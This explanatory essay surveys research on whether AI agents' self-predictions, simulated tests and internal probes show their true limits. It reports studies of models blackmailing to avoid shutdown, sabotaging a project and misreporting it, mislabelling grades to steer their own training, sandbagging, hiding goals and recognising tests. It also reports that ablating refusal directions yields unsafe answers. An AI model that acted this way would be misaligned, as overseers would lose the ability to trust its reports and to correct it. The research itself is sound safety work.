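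On tests where a high rate is harmful, models predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. This was the one consistent effect of asking models about themselves. A developer who asks an agent whether it would forge an invoice should therefore expect a flattering answer, even if the agent does not intend to deceive anyone.

The tests covered existing behaviour, and the researchers could not tell whether some models behaved well because they recognised they were being tested. Even so, predicting how a model behaves now should be easier than predicting how it would behave with new powers.

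Earlier comparisons of models' self-reports with their behavior often used personality tests written for people, so poor results might have meant only that the questions did not suit AI models. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 new items about habits such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. Each of 25 models responded to every item 30 times, and the models described themselves very consistently.

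Contreras then collected 2,500 responses to ordinary prompts. Three AI judges rated all of them, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The people's ratings correlated with the judges' at 0.51 on average, so the models differed in ways that observers could see. The models' self-descriptions correlated with the people's ratings at only 0.09 on average (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18).

Caution is the trait closest to restraint, and the people rated it more reliably than any other trait. The models' descriptions of their own caution correlated at −0.14 with these ratings. Llama 4 Maverick, for instance, described itself as slightly less cautious than the average model, but people rated it as much more cautious. Wordiness had the highest correlation, at 0.40, though even its interval included zero.

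Models have little to gain from lying about some habits, such as whether they search the web before or after giving a first answer. *AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) recorded 23 such habits as agents carried out everyday tasks, then asked 14 of the models to choose the option that best described their usual behaviour. The models chose correctly 50.9% of the time on average, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. The best model reached 69.6% and the worst 34.8%. These results suggest that models often fail the first condition, knowing what they would do, so even their honest answers can be wrong.

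### Knowing what is right and doing it

A model may also judge correctly that an act is wrong and then do it. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared models' moral judgments with their actions in 248 short scenarios. In one, a hospital administrator called Dana has to enter an average emergency-room wait of 38 minutes. A figure below 30 would earn a bonus that pays for three jobs, including hers. The model OLMo-3 consistently chose the honest figure when asked what Dana should do, but it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 trials when told that it was Dana.

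This shows why a developer should not treat "forging invoices is wrong" as equivalent to "I would not forge an invoice". It was not a test of self-prediction, though, because the model never predicted what it would do in Dana's place.

In 19% of the scenarios selected for the main analysis, OLMo-3 usually took an action it had judged wrong, compared with 10% when the researcher removed the pressure. The selection depended partly on how the model had acted, so 19% is not its general rate. In matched scenarios, the difference was about 10 percentage points, with an interval from 0 to 19. The effect was smaller but clearer, at about 5 points, on a finer measure based on the probabilities the model gave to each option.

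Part of the gap between the model's judgment and its actions may come from the method, since the model reasoned before judging but had to act at once. It acted more in line with its judgment when it first reasoned about the stakes. Only two of the five models tested showed a gap caused by pressure. Two of the models tested came from the same original Llama weights, and of that pair only the version that Meta had trained further showed the gap. The gap therefore depends on later training, so developers may be able to reduce it.

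The problem also occurs outside moral questions. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives three examples in which a model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and still tried to move in that direction.

### Evidence that models know something about themselves

A model has *privileged access* if it can learn about its own behaviour in a way that an equally well-informed observer cannot. Binder and colleagues tested for this by training models to predict their own responses and training other models to predict the same responses. The models predicted themselves better than the other models did. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from this and similar work that models are better at modelling themselves than at modelling other models, because each has access to the concepts it has learned. But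 it adds that this doesn't show they are aware of how they reach a decision.

Binder and colleagues' models had only modest success. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young point out that the models had to predict things such as the second character of an answer, and that their advantage did not extend to longer answers. Predicting what an agent would do over several days with access to a bank account is much harder.

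*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reviews a more demanding experiment, in which researchers trained models to choose between options using randomly chosen weights for the options' features. When asked how much weight they gave each feature, two models gave answers that correlated with the true weights at 0.54 and 0.50. For models without the training, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so the trained models were not relying on common sense. The trained models also could not work out the weights from their earlier choices, because each question came in a separate conversation. But they may have stored a fact about their preferences during training and remembered it, rather than observing how they made a choice.

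Either explanation would be useful to a developer. If training gave an agent a limit of 100 and an accurate belief that it would stop there, a developer could learn the limit by asking, without raising the ceiling. Betley and colleagues similarly found that models they had trained in a harmful habit, writing insecure code, could say so without being trained to describe themselves. But both habits had appeared in the training examples. An agent that had never raised more than 60 would have no examples of stopping at 100 to learn from.

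Other tests found no privileged access. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes one in which models estimated their own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is. They were no more accurate than when they estimated other models' temperatures. The survey concludes that privileged access is possible on certain tasks in favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable.

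### Teaching a model about itself

Training can improve self-prediction and may do so efficiently. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites evidence that models need less data to learn to explain themselves than to learn to explain other models.

Blandfort and Pawar tried this by training four models on records of their own behaviour. The models became better at predicting the kinds of behaviour in the records, but the training also changed how they behaved. Suppose a model gives in to pushback 30% of the time, and its developers train it to say so. If the training lowers the rate to 15%, the model will still report 30%. The developers could measure the rate again and retrain the model on the new figure, but that might change the rate again.

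The improvement was also narrow. Models that learned to predict their overall rates did not get better at predicting those rates from the exact test questions. Blandfort and Pawar found no broad transfer from one kind of behaviour to another. This is a serious limitation for the fundraising agent, because its developers have no record of what it does at 500, so they have no correct answer to teach it.

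### What people say they would pay

Economists meet the same difficulty when they ask people what they would pay for something without a market price, such as a cleaner river. People tend to name a larger sum when they don't have to pay it, which is called *hypothetical bias*. In 2005, James Murphy and colleagues pooled 28 studies that had measured hypothetical and real payments in the same way. The median ratio of hypothetical to real payments was 1.35, and some ratios were far higher.

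Economists can scale down people's answers about what they would pay by comparing them with real payments. Developers cannot work out a similar correction for a system's answers about a limit that no agent has ever been able to exceed, because there is no actual behavior to compare them with.

People's predictions of their own moral choices are unreliable too. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite experiments by FeldmanHall and colleagues, who found that people's answers to hypothetical moral problems differed more from their actual choices when they had less information about the context. Bostyn and colleagues found that people's answers to hypothetical dilemmas about harming one to save several did not predict what they did when they faced such a dilemma. Expertise doesn't seem to solve the problem, since studies generally find that ethics professors behave no better than their colleagues.

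People can at least draw on years of experience of their own behaviour. Yet in Nisbett and Wilson's classic experiments, described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), participants confidently explained their choices with reasons that were shown not to have caused them.

### What a denial or an admission is worth

An agent's statement that it would keep to its limits if it had more power gives little information, because agents that would and agents that wouldn't both have reason to say so. An admission that it would not is more informative, much like a suspect's confession compared with a plea of not guilty.

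Suppose an agent with a bound at 100 says 98% of the time that it would stop there, and an agent without the bound says so 90% of the time. A developer who is 50% confident in the bound should become only 52% confident after the agent says it would stop. If the agent instead says it would continue, the developer should be 83% confident that it has no bound. These rates are invented, but models tend to flatter themselves, which gives some reason to expect that agents will commonly say they would stop, whether or not it is true. An agent that is waiting for a better opportunity has a further reason to deny its ambitions.

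An admission is still not proof that a model lacks the bound. The model may be imitating a character from a story about a power-hungry AI, or giving the answer it predicts users want. If 10% of agents with the bound also said they would continue, an admission would not distinguish them from agents without it. The lack of an admission is only weak evidence that an agent has the bound, because nine in ten agents without it would deny that they would continue.

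Developers could measure these rates for a harmless limit. In the earlier example, the developer could ask each of the 100 fundraising agents whether it would stop at 100 if the ceiling were raised, then raise the ceiling and compare each answer with what the agent does. The results would show how much to trust such answers about small sums in a test account, but not necessarily about seizing power.

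She would also have to avoid penalising admissions in training. Penalising them might teach the agents that lack the bound to say "I would stop" without changing what they would do. Other tests that developers train against carry the same risk.

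## Can simulated opportunities stand in for real ones?

A developer can lead an agent to believe it has more power and watch what it does, rather than ask what it would do. Suppose she connects the fundraising agent to a simulated bank in which the donors appear to hold 500 units. If the agent believes the simulation is real, a bound at 100 stops it, as far as it can tell, from collecting another 400 units that it could get. If it collects all 500 anyway, no donor loses anything.

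The result counts as evidence about the bound only if three things are true:

1. The agent believes that the opportunity is real.
2. It could take the opportunity, which includes noticing it.
3. It has enough to gain by taking it.

A deterred agent meets the third condition only if it thinks no auditor is watching. A waiting agent must also expect no better opportunity later.

These conditions together determine *p*, the chance that an agent without the bound reveals that it lacks it in one episode. Suppose such an agent takes the simulation for real 40% of the time, could take the money in 80% of those cases, and wants it enough to do so in half of the cases that remain. Then *p* is 16%, and 20 independent episodes in which the agent leaves the money alone would raise a developer's confidence in the bound from 50% to 97%. The developer learns nothing from such episodes if an agent without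 the bound would always recognise the simulation and behave well in it.

### Blackmail in a simulated company

The best-known test of this kind is the agentic misalignment study by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, which Anthropic published in June 2025. According to the news site The Decoder, the researchers had 16 models from several companies work as email agents in simulated firms, with access to sensitive data and no human checking their messages. In one scenario, the model learned that a manager was about to shut it down and was having an affair.

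Fortune (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The researchers told Fortune that they had forced the models to choose between failure and harm, whereas real workplaces usually offer other options, so these rates do not estimate how often such models would blackmail anyone in ordinary work. One of the researchers, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, says that blackmail was hard to produce at first. The team had to add details that ruled out the alternatives, such as an unreachable chief executive.

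The researchers also asked Claude whether it thought the scenario was real or an evaluation. It blackmailed in 55% of the runs where it concluded the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded it was being tested.

Claude may behave better because it thinks somebody is checking, but the researchers did not randomly assign whether it believed the scenario was real. Careful reasoning might instead have made Claude both more suspicious of the scenario and more reluctant to blackmail.

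If the belief does cause the difference, a test could greatly understate the danger. Suppose a model with these two rates recognises 90% of tests and mistakes 5% of equivalent real situations for tests. It would blackmail in about 11% of tests and 53% of real situations.

### Measuring evaluation awareness

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. The simplest measure is how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it may be in a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, published a study in which OpenAI's o3 sometimes wrote remarks such as "This looks like a test of alignment". These thoughts affected how often it misbehaved.

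In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that during one stretch of o3's training, the share of alignment tests in which the model voiced suspicion that it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. That stretch came before any safety training and included no alignment tasks, so this awareness was a by-product of making the model more capable. Safety training can add to it. In a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo says that some of the alignment training in the joint study at least doubled evaluation awareness.

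A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. In one OpenAI scenario that tempts a model to falsify a log, an early version of o3 reasoned about grading or oversight in 54.9% of runs and misbehaved in 95.2%. For the released version, the figures were 2.7% and 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model now behaved well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its suspicions.

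Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared the internal activity of six open models with what the models wrote. In every model, the internal activity distinguished test questions from ordinary conversations well above chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to the test questions showed no sign that the model was aware of being tested, and the internal signal for each question barely correlated with what the model wrote in reply.

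Researchers can also ask models directly whether a transcript comes from a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) did this with 12 models, using transcripts of tests and of real use. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would earn 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. Some of this may reflect style, since every model rated transcripts written by Claude as more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models. The task also measures whether a model can spot a test when asked, not whether it considers the possibility unprompted while working.

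### How awareness has grown

Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the share of tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced awareness of being tested rose from 20% to 80% over its training. In October 2025, Anthropic withheld the full results of its blackmail tests and similar scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5. The company wrote in the system card (the developer's report on a model) that it did not trust the results to show how the model would behave in a real emergency, because the model often recognised the tests (quoted in Willison, 2025).

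System cards from 2026 describe the same problem in newer models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that this model said it was being tested less often than its predecessor did, but could often tell tests from real use without saying so. hugobowne's *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the Claude Mythos Preview system card, reports that an analysis of internal activity suggested the model privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. Anthropic reported in May that awareness of being tested had only modest effects on the behaviour of Claude Opus 4.8. In June, it described stated awareness in Claude Sonnet 5 as "significantly higher than in prior models", and it found significant awareness in Mythos 5 that the model did not always state.

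Chinese models show the same trend. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports a finding by the laboratory Neo Research that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of their American counterparts within months. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, names Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among the models.

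These figures come from different tests and measures, so they do not form a single curve. Even so, Heidari and colleagues recount that one outside evaluator declined to judge whether a frontier model was misaligned because the model so often said it was being tested.

### Does a model behave better when it recognises a test?

The clearest way to find out whether simulated opportunities can stand in for real ones is to change only what the model believes. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, went from 57% to 53%. peralice describes the work as very tentative, and the comparison covers a single task, but it suggests that one version of a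 model can ignore such information while the next acts on it.

Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings and in roughly similar real coding sessions. The models voiced awareness of being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of real sessions. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

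The models' beliefs about the test's purpose may explain this result. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it measured respect for warnings, but 22.8% of the time when they thought it measured resistance to malicious instructions hidden in their material. Models that believed the latter would have reason to ignore a warning. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they studied only six models and that their tests matched real sessions only approximately.

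Other results conflict on how much thoughts about being tested change a model's behavior. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites two studies. In the 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo, inserting or deleting such thoughts changed how often models acted covertly. In a later study of open models, the same kind of change had at most small effects on their answers. A developer therefore cannot correct a test result by a standard amount. She would have to know what the model suspected, what it thought the test was measuring, and how much it cared.

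### Varying what the model stands to gain

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the blackmail study, tested the condition about gain separately. The researchers told each model that it was an automatic grader in an AI company's training process. Each model read a transcript in which a Claude model refused an instruction on ethical grounds, for example an instruction to help with an experiment meant to distress AI systems. The grader had to say whether the Claude model had complied, and the correct label was always "non-compliant".

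The researchers then varied which transcripts the company would use to train future models out of the behaviour shown in them. In one version it would use those labelled non-compliant, and in the other those labelled compliant.

| Grader | Wrong labels when the correct label would discourage refusals | Wrong labels when the correct label would not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.6% | 16.7% |
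| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4% | 3.3% |

The transcripts and the correct answers were identical, so the difference came from what the model expected its label to cause. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 gave wrong labels between 1.1% and 14.4% of the time in the first version. Lynch and colleagues warn against concluding that these models are more honest graders, because their test used refusals that Claude models tend to regard as morally important. A model with little interest in the outcome a test offers will pass whether or not it has scruples about pursuing that outcome.

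The experiment is also relevant to the complaint that the blackmail study gave models no acceptable alternative. When Lynch and colleagues let the graders decline to give a label, the Claude models mostly declined, and wrong labels fell to between 4.4% and 26.7% in the version of the experiment that had produced the most. This option eliminated most, but not all, of the misconduct seen when models had to give a label.

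### The fooled-system objection

In the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares consider a more ambitious test, in which developers convince a fairly weak AI that it could overpower its operators, then train it not to try. They object that an AI that falls for a fake option differs from the AI that will later have a real one. It is less capable, since it can be fooled, and it has only been told that it has a weapon, rather than having built one and understood in detail how it works. A training method that passes this test has therefore worked only on AIs weak enough to be fooled.

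Simulated opportunities are least able to stand in for real ones when the AI would have to create the opportunity itself, because a developer cannot convincingly simulate a plan she is not clever enough to think of. They work better when the opportunity is a password to an account with money in it, because she can make a fake account match a real one in every respect the agent can check, including its balance.

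The objection also applies mainly to tests that the agent passes. A failure can teach a developer something even if the agent would see through most tests, because she needs only one occasion on which it does not. Lynch and colleagues also staged a scenario in which a model worked as a research agent on a project to remove a model's capacity for introspection, after its superiors had overruled its objection. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the project in 19 of 20 runs. It did so secretly in 11 of these, and in the run that the researchers describe most fully, it reported that everything had gone normally and admitted the truth only when questioned directly. A model with a strict rule against deceiving its operators would not have deceived them in any run.

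Ten of the other models committed no secret sabotage in 20 runs each, which is much less conclusive. By the researchers' statistical method, zero cases in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 16%, even before allowing for models that recognised the test.

A failure can also mislead, if the model treats the scenario as fiction and acts out the role it thinks the story requires. Gemini voiced suspicion that it was being tested in 12 of its 20 runs. It secretly sabotaged the project in 7 of those 12 and in 4 of the other 8, so voicing suspicion made little difference. But the numbers are small, and the model may have had suspicions it did not voice. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cites separate work on Gemini agents in which more realistic settings and fewer nudges towards misconduct reduced sabotage almost to zero.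 A failure should therefore count most if it persists as the scenario becomes more realistic.

### Making tests more realistic

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a model can recognise a test. The environment may look artificial, for instance because a simulated tool returns implausible results, or the task may be one the model would hardly ever meet in real use.

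Better simulation makes the test environment more convincing. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute modelled their simulation on a real coding assistant and gave it ordinary tasks from the institute's own work. Models were close to chance at telling the results from records of real use, and the best was right 62% of the time. Developers can also remove identifying details from real conversations and let a new model continue them. *Improving Evaluation Realism* reports that models then suspect a test about as often as they do in real use. According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that a model may notice inconsistencies even in these simulations, and that a setting that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

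The task is harder to disguise. When Souly and colleagues used the same simulation to offer models a chance to sabotage safety research, the models could again distinguish the simulation from real use. The researchers point out that this matters less if the real opportunity would look just as suspicious, because the model would then have the same doubts about both. Nobody knows whether a real opportunity for an act such as seizing power would look as suspicious as a simulated one.

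Souly and colleagues tested four models. None sabotaged the research, although two often refused to take part in it. Souly and colleagues treat this as initial evidence in the models' favour, but add that they might have missed a model that would sabotage research only when highly confident of not being caught.

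## Can a model's internals show whether it is unwilling or unable?

Suppose the fundraising agent has had the password to the donors' account for a month and has never used it. It may have overlooked the password, failed to work out how to use it, or thought of taking the money and decided against it. A log of its actions would look the same in each case, but the computation inside the network would differ, and developers can record every number in that computation.

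The table shows what they might hope to find for each explanation of the clean record.

| Why the money is still there | What the network might contain |
|---|---|
| The agent is unaware | No trace of the option |
| It is unable | The option, then a plan that breaks down |
| It is really bounded | The option, then a rejection that doesn't depend on who is watching |
| It is deterred | The option, together with the risk of being caught |
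| It is waiting | The option, together with a better chance later |

Real networks are probably not this simple. The option may be present in a form the developers' tools can't detect. A trustworthy agent might also show no trace of it, just as an honest treasurer doesn't consider theft every time she opens the safe. Finding no trace of the option is therefore consistent with both ignorance and deep-seated honesty.

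### Reading and changing activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in a series of layers. At each layer, the model's state for a token is a list of thousands of numbers called *activations*. We can treat this list as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Many concepts correspond roughly to directions in that space.

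A *probe* is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as its input. To build one for deception, developers might record the activations while a model plays an honest character and again while it plays a dishonest one. They find weights *w* for which the weighted sum *w* · *x* of the activations *x* is high for the dishonest examples and low for the honest ones. A high score on new text shows that the activations resemble those in the dishonest examples. It doesn't show that the model is using this information, or that the probe has picked up dishonesty rather than something else the dishonest examples had in common.

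*Steering* tests whether a direction in a model's activations affects its behaviour. Developers average the activations over each of two sets of prompts, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to a length of 1 to get a direction *r*. While the model runs, they replace its activations *x* with *x* + α*r*, where α sets the strength. *Ablation* removes the direction by replacing *x* with *x* − (*x* · *r*)*r*. For example, in two dimensions, if *x* is (3, 4) and *r* is (1, 0), steering with an α of 5 gives (8, 4) and ablation gives (0, 4).

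Adding random noise to the weights is a cruder method. Noise usually makes a model worse because it damages what the model has learned. But if a model is holding back, the noise may disrupt that restraint before it ruins the skill, raising the model's score. Researchers divide the best accuracy at any noise level by the accuracy without noise to get an *improvement ratio*. A rise from 40% to 50% gives a ratio of 1.25.

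### Knowledge behind a refusal

Ordinary safety training provides the clearest case of a model withholding answers it can give. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues computed the difference between a chat model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests, then removed that direction at every layer and token while the model responded to 100 harmful requests. The models refused nearly all of these requests before the change, but afterward they refused far less often and gave unsafe answers. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests.

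Removing a direction cannot teach a model how to pick a lock, so if the altered model gives correct instructions, it must have known them already. Its earlier refusals were therefore not due to ignorance. Further training lacks this advantage because it might teach the model something new while bringing out what it already knows.

Recognising harm and refusing to help also seem to be partly separate inside a model. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes work by Zhao and colleagues. They found one direction for harmfulness where the model reads the request and another for refusal just after it. Some prompts that trick a model into answering suppress the refusal but leave in place the model's internal judgement that the request is harmful. Finding this judgement with a probe therefore doesn't show that the model will act on it.

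The method requires examples of refusal. Developers can compute a refusal direction for chat models because these models often refuse harmful requests. An agent that has never been able to raise more than 60 units has never refused to raise a 101st, so developers have no activations from such a refusal to compare.

### "I won't" and "I can't"

Models also decline requests because they lack an ability or information. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared eleven kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. For each kind, they computed a direction from 32 prompts that called for a refusal and 32 that didn't.

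The directions differed, with most pairs in one model scoring between 0.4 and 0.6 on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The directions also fell into two groups, one for refusals based on safety or policy and one for refusals due to a lack of ability or information. Removing a safety direction made safety refusals collapse but left refusal rates of roughly 30% to 50% for requests that were unsupported, incomplete or otherwise impossible to answer.

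This looks like an internal difference between unwilling and unable, but other results from the same study make it less useful. On a pooled set of refused prompts, removing the main safety direction turned only 2% to 14% of the refusals into answers, depending on the model, while removing a direction computed from all eleven kinds of refusal together turned 70% to 87% into answers. The different kinds of refusal therefore share much of the same internal mechanism.

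Adding almost any of the eleven directions also made the models refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests, but the reason they gave depended on the direction. With a direction taken from unsupported requests, they tended to describe a task as impossible. With some of the safety directions, they described it as harmful or illegal. A model can therefore say it is unable to do a task that it can do, so developers can't rely on the wording of a refusal to identify its cause.

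The model also declined to try in the "can't" refusals. An agent that attempts a theft and fails would be unable in a different sense, and its activations might be quite different.

### Probing for sandbagging

In the auditing game run by Taylor and colleagues, auditors had to find two sandbagging models among five. They trained deception probes much like the one described above. On many of the tests, the probes gave clearly raised scores for Cedar, one of the two sandbaggers. After the game, the researchers found that Cedar's probe scores fell when they supplied the password that restored its full ability, even among equally correct answers. In noughts and crosses, however, the probes indicated more deception when Cedar played well.

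But the auditors did not trust the probes enough to act on them. At the end of the first phase, they were confident that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy.

The auditors had reasons to doubt the deception probes. The team that prepared the models had trained a harmless one to overuse double negatives and to repeat the options in multiple-choice questions, expecting both habits to trigger the probes, and both did. The auditors could see the cause but had no clean way to correct for it. The probes failed altogether on Oak, the other sandbagger. The auditors discovered this when they told Oak to underperform and its deception score didn't rise, so the failure did not mislead them.

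The researchers tried adding noise to the weights only after the game. The average improvement ratio was 1.094 (standard deviation 0.116) on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.038 (standard deviation 0.076) on tasks where it was performing well. The difference was statistically significant but of little practical use. If the ratios are normally distributed, a ratio above 1.1 would occur on about 48% of the sandbagged tasks and 21% of the others, so finding one would raise a 50% suspicion of sandbagging to about 70%. Models that had only been told to underperform were much easier to detect, with ratios of around 2.

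They also tried *sparse autoencoders*, separate networks that break activations down into features people can try to name. Both sandbaggers showed suspicious features, such as ones related to hedging or programming errors. But in the ordinary Llama model that both sandbaggers were made from, the most active feature during the tests concerned refusing unethical requests, although that model refused nothing. An auditor could easily have taken this as evidence of sandbagging.

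The sandbaggers had learned to imitate a weaker model's answers, and Taylor and colleagues suggest that they may not have represented themselves as underperforming on purpose, in which case there was no intention to detect. A model that sandbags to serve a goal of its own might represent that intention and so be easier to detect, or it might be harder to detect if it adapts to the search. The rules also forbade training the models to defeat internal detectors, although earlier research has shown that such training is possible.

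### Auditing models with planted objectives

An auditor looking for an unknown goal has a harder task than one who knows which test a model may be failing. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to believe that the programs used to score its answers had certain biases, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. The model learned to exploit these biases and to hide that it was doing so. The researchers then asked teams of auditors to discover the objective, giving some of them access to the model's internals.

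Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *AuditBench*. They made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and trained them not to confess. Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as the investigator, examined every model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour each time.

With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. Its best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a helper model write many varied openings, which the target model continued as plain text. This tool needed no access to the target's internals. Steering the target towards honesty reduced the success rate to 22.3%.

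How much internal tools helped depended on how a model had learned its behaviour. For models that had learned from documents describing the behaviour and had also received the milder form of training against confession, the tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. For models that had learned from examples of the behaviour, the tools made almost no difference. If the fundraising agent developed a goal of getting ever more money, it did so by being rewarded for raising money, which is closer to learning from examples than from documents. Its goal may therefore be among the harder ones to detect with internal tools.

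The investigator also failed to use good evidence from some tools, because it neglected the tool, couldn't tell the evidence from noise, or drew the wrong conclusion.

### Words a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduce a tool that turns activations into a list of words. Let *h* be the activations at some layer. A small change to *h* affects the activations at the last layer, and a matrix of derivatives gives the size of each effect. The researchers average this matrix over a thousand prompts, and over the current and later positions in each, to get a matrix *J*. They then compute

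scores = *W* · norm(*J h*),

where norm rescales the result and *W* is the matrix the model itself uses to turn its final activations into scores for possible next tokens. The highest-scoring words are those that *h* tends to make the model say, now or later, in contexts of many kinds. Gurnee and colleagues call this the *Jacobian lens*.

The researchers applied the method to the misaligned model from the 2025 audit. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words at the start of its answers, even when the prompt was "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared for any prompt in a comparison model without the planted objective. An older method that skips the averaged matrix found neither word at the same positions in the audited model. However, the researchers knew which words to look for, and an auditor would have had to pick them out from a list of mostly ordinary words such as "assistant"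 and "chat".

The lens can also show whether a model overlooked something or chose not to mention it. In a test of Claude Opus 4.5, an auditing program returned fabricated search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded one of its safety teams. The model's reply did not mention the results, which could have meant that it missed them. But the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" as the model read the results, so it had noticed them and taken them for an attempt to manipulate it.

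In a test of Claude Opus 4.6, the model tried to find a security flaw in some code, failed, and decided to plant one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" as the model changed its plan and "fake" on the word "add", before the model had written anything about deception. An auditor could use such a reading to find the point at which a model that was unable to do a task began to act dishonestly.

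An internal objection doesn't necessarily restrain a model. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between options such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then wrote the opening of its answer to favor the option it had previously rejected. "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens, yet in 88% of cases the model still argued for the option it had been given. If the lens showed "BUT" as an agent approached the donors' account, a developer would have evidence of reluctance but would not know whether the agent would stop.

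### Removing the suspicion of a test

In the original blackmail study, Claude blackmailed more often when it concluded that the scenario was real, but the experiment did not control what it believed. Gurnee and colleagues intervened on that belief directly. They put Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a similar blackmail scenario and used a lens to read its activations before it wrote anything. The lens showed the words "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". They then removed the directions for "fake", "scenario", "simulation" and similar words, and ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each.

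| | Activations unchanged | Test-related directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Model wrote that it was being tested | 71% | 3% |
| Model attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs |

The unaltered model did not attempt blackmail in any of its 180 runs, which would normally imply a true rate of no more than about 2%. The altered model attempted it in 7% of runs. The model had been able to attempt blackmail all along, had represented the opportunity, and had held back partly because it recognised the test. More runs of the unaltered model in this scenario would not have revealed this.

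The other 167 runs are evidence in the model's favour. It generally declined for ethical reasons, and in the researchers' examples it treated the threat of being shut down as real. They conclude that its good behaviour did not come solely from recognising the test. Removing the directions for words such as "hypothetical" and "experiment" could also have impaired the model's judgement in other ways, because those directions probably help it reason about more than tests.

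This makes a model less suspicious by changing its internals instead of making the simulation more realistic, so developers don't have to build a convincing fake world. But it removes only the suspicions they know how to find, and the model could still doubt the scenario in some other form.

### Can training guarantee honest answers?

Developers would have less need to read activations if they could train a model to report its beliefs honestly. Researchers call this the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, where "latent" facts are those the questioner cannot observe. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that a large class of training methods cannot guarantee a solution.

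In their example, an AI learns to judge whether code is correct, and a human engineer marks its answers. An honest AI gives the answer it considers most probable. An *evaluation simulator* gives the answer it expects the engineer to believe. If the engineer is right about every piece of code in training, the two AIs give the same answers and earn the same scores. But when code has a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice, the honest AI reports the flaw and the simulator says the code is correct.

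The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- Feedback depends only on the AI's behaviour and on facts the developers can observe.
- The evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere.
- The training method is indifferent between all AIs that are *robustly capable*, meaning that they act in the best possible way for the training goal under all the conditions training covers.
- The developers and the AI describe the world with the same set of variables.

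Under these assumptions, training may produce the simulator. The result is worse if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an AI can learn to predict. A companion theorem shows that, under further technical conditions, every robustly capable AI is then a simulator, because simulating the evaluator is rewarded more than honesty.

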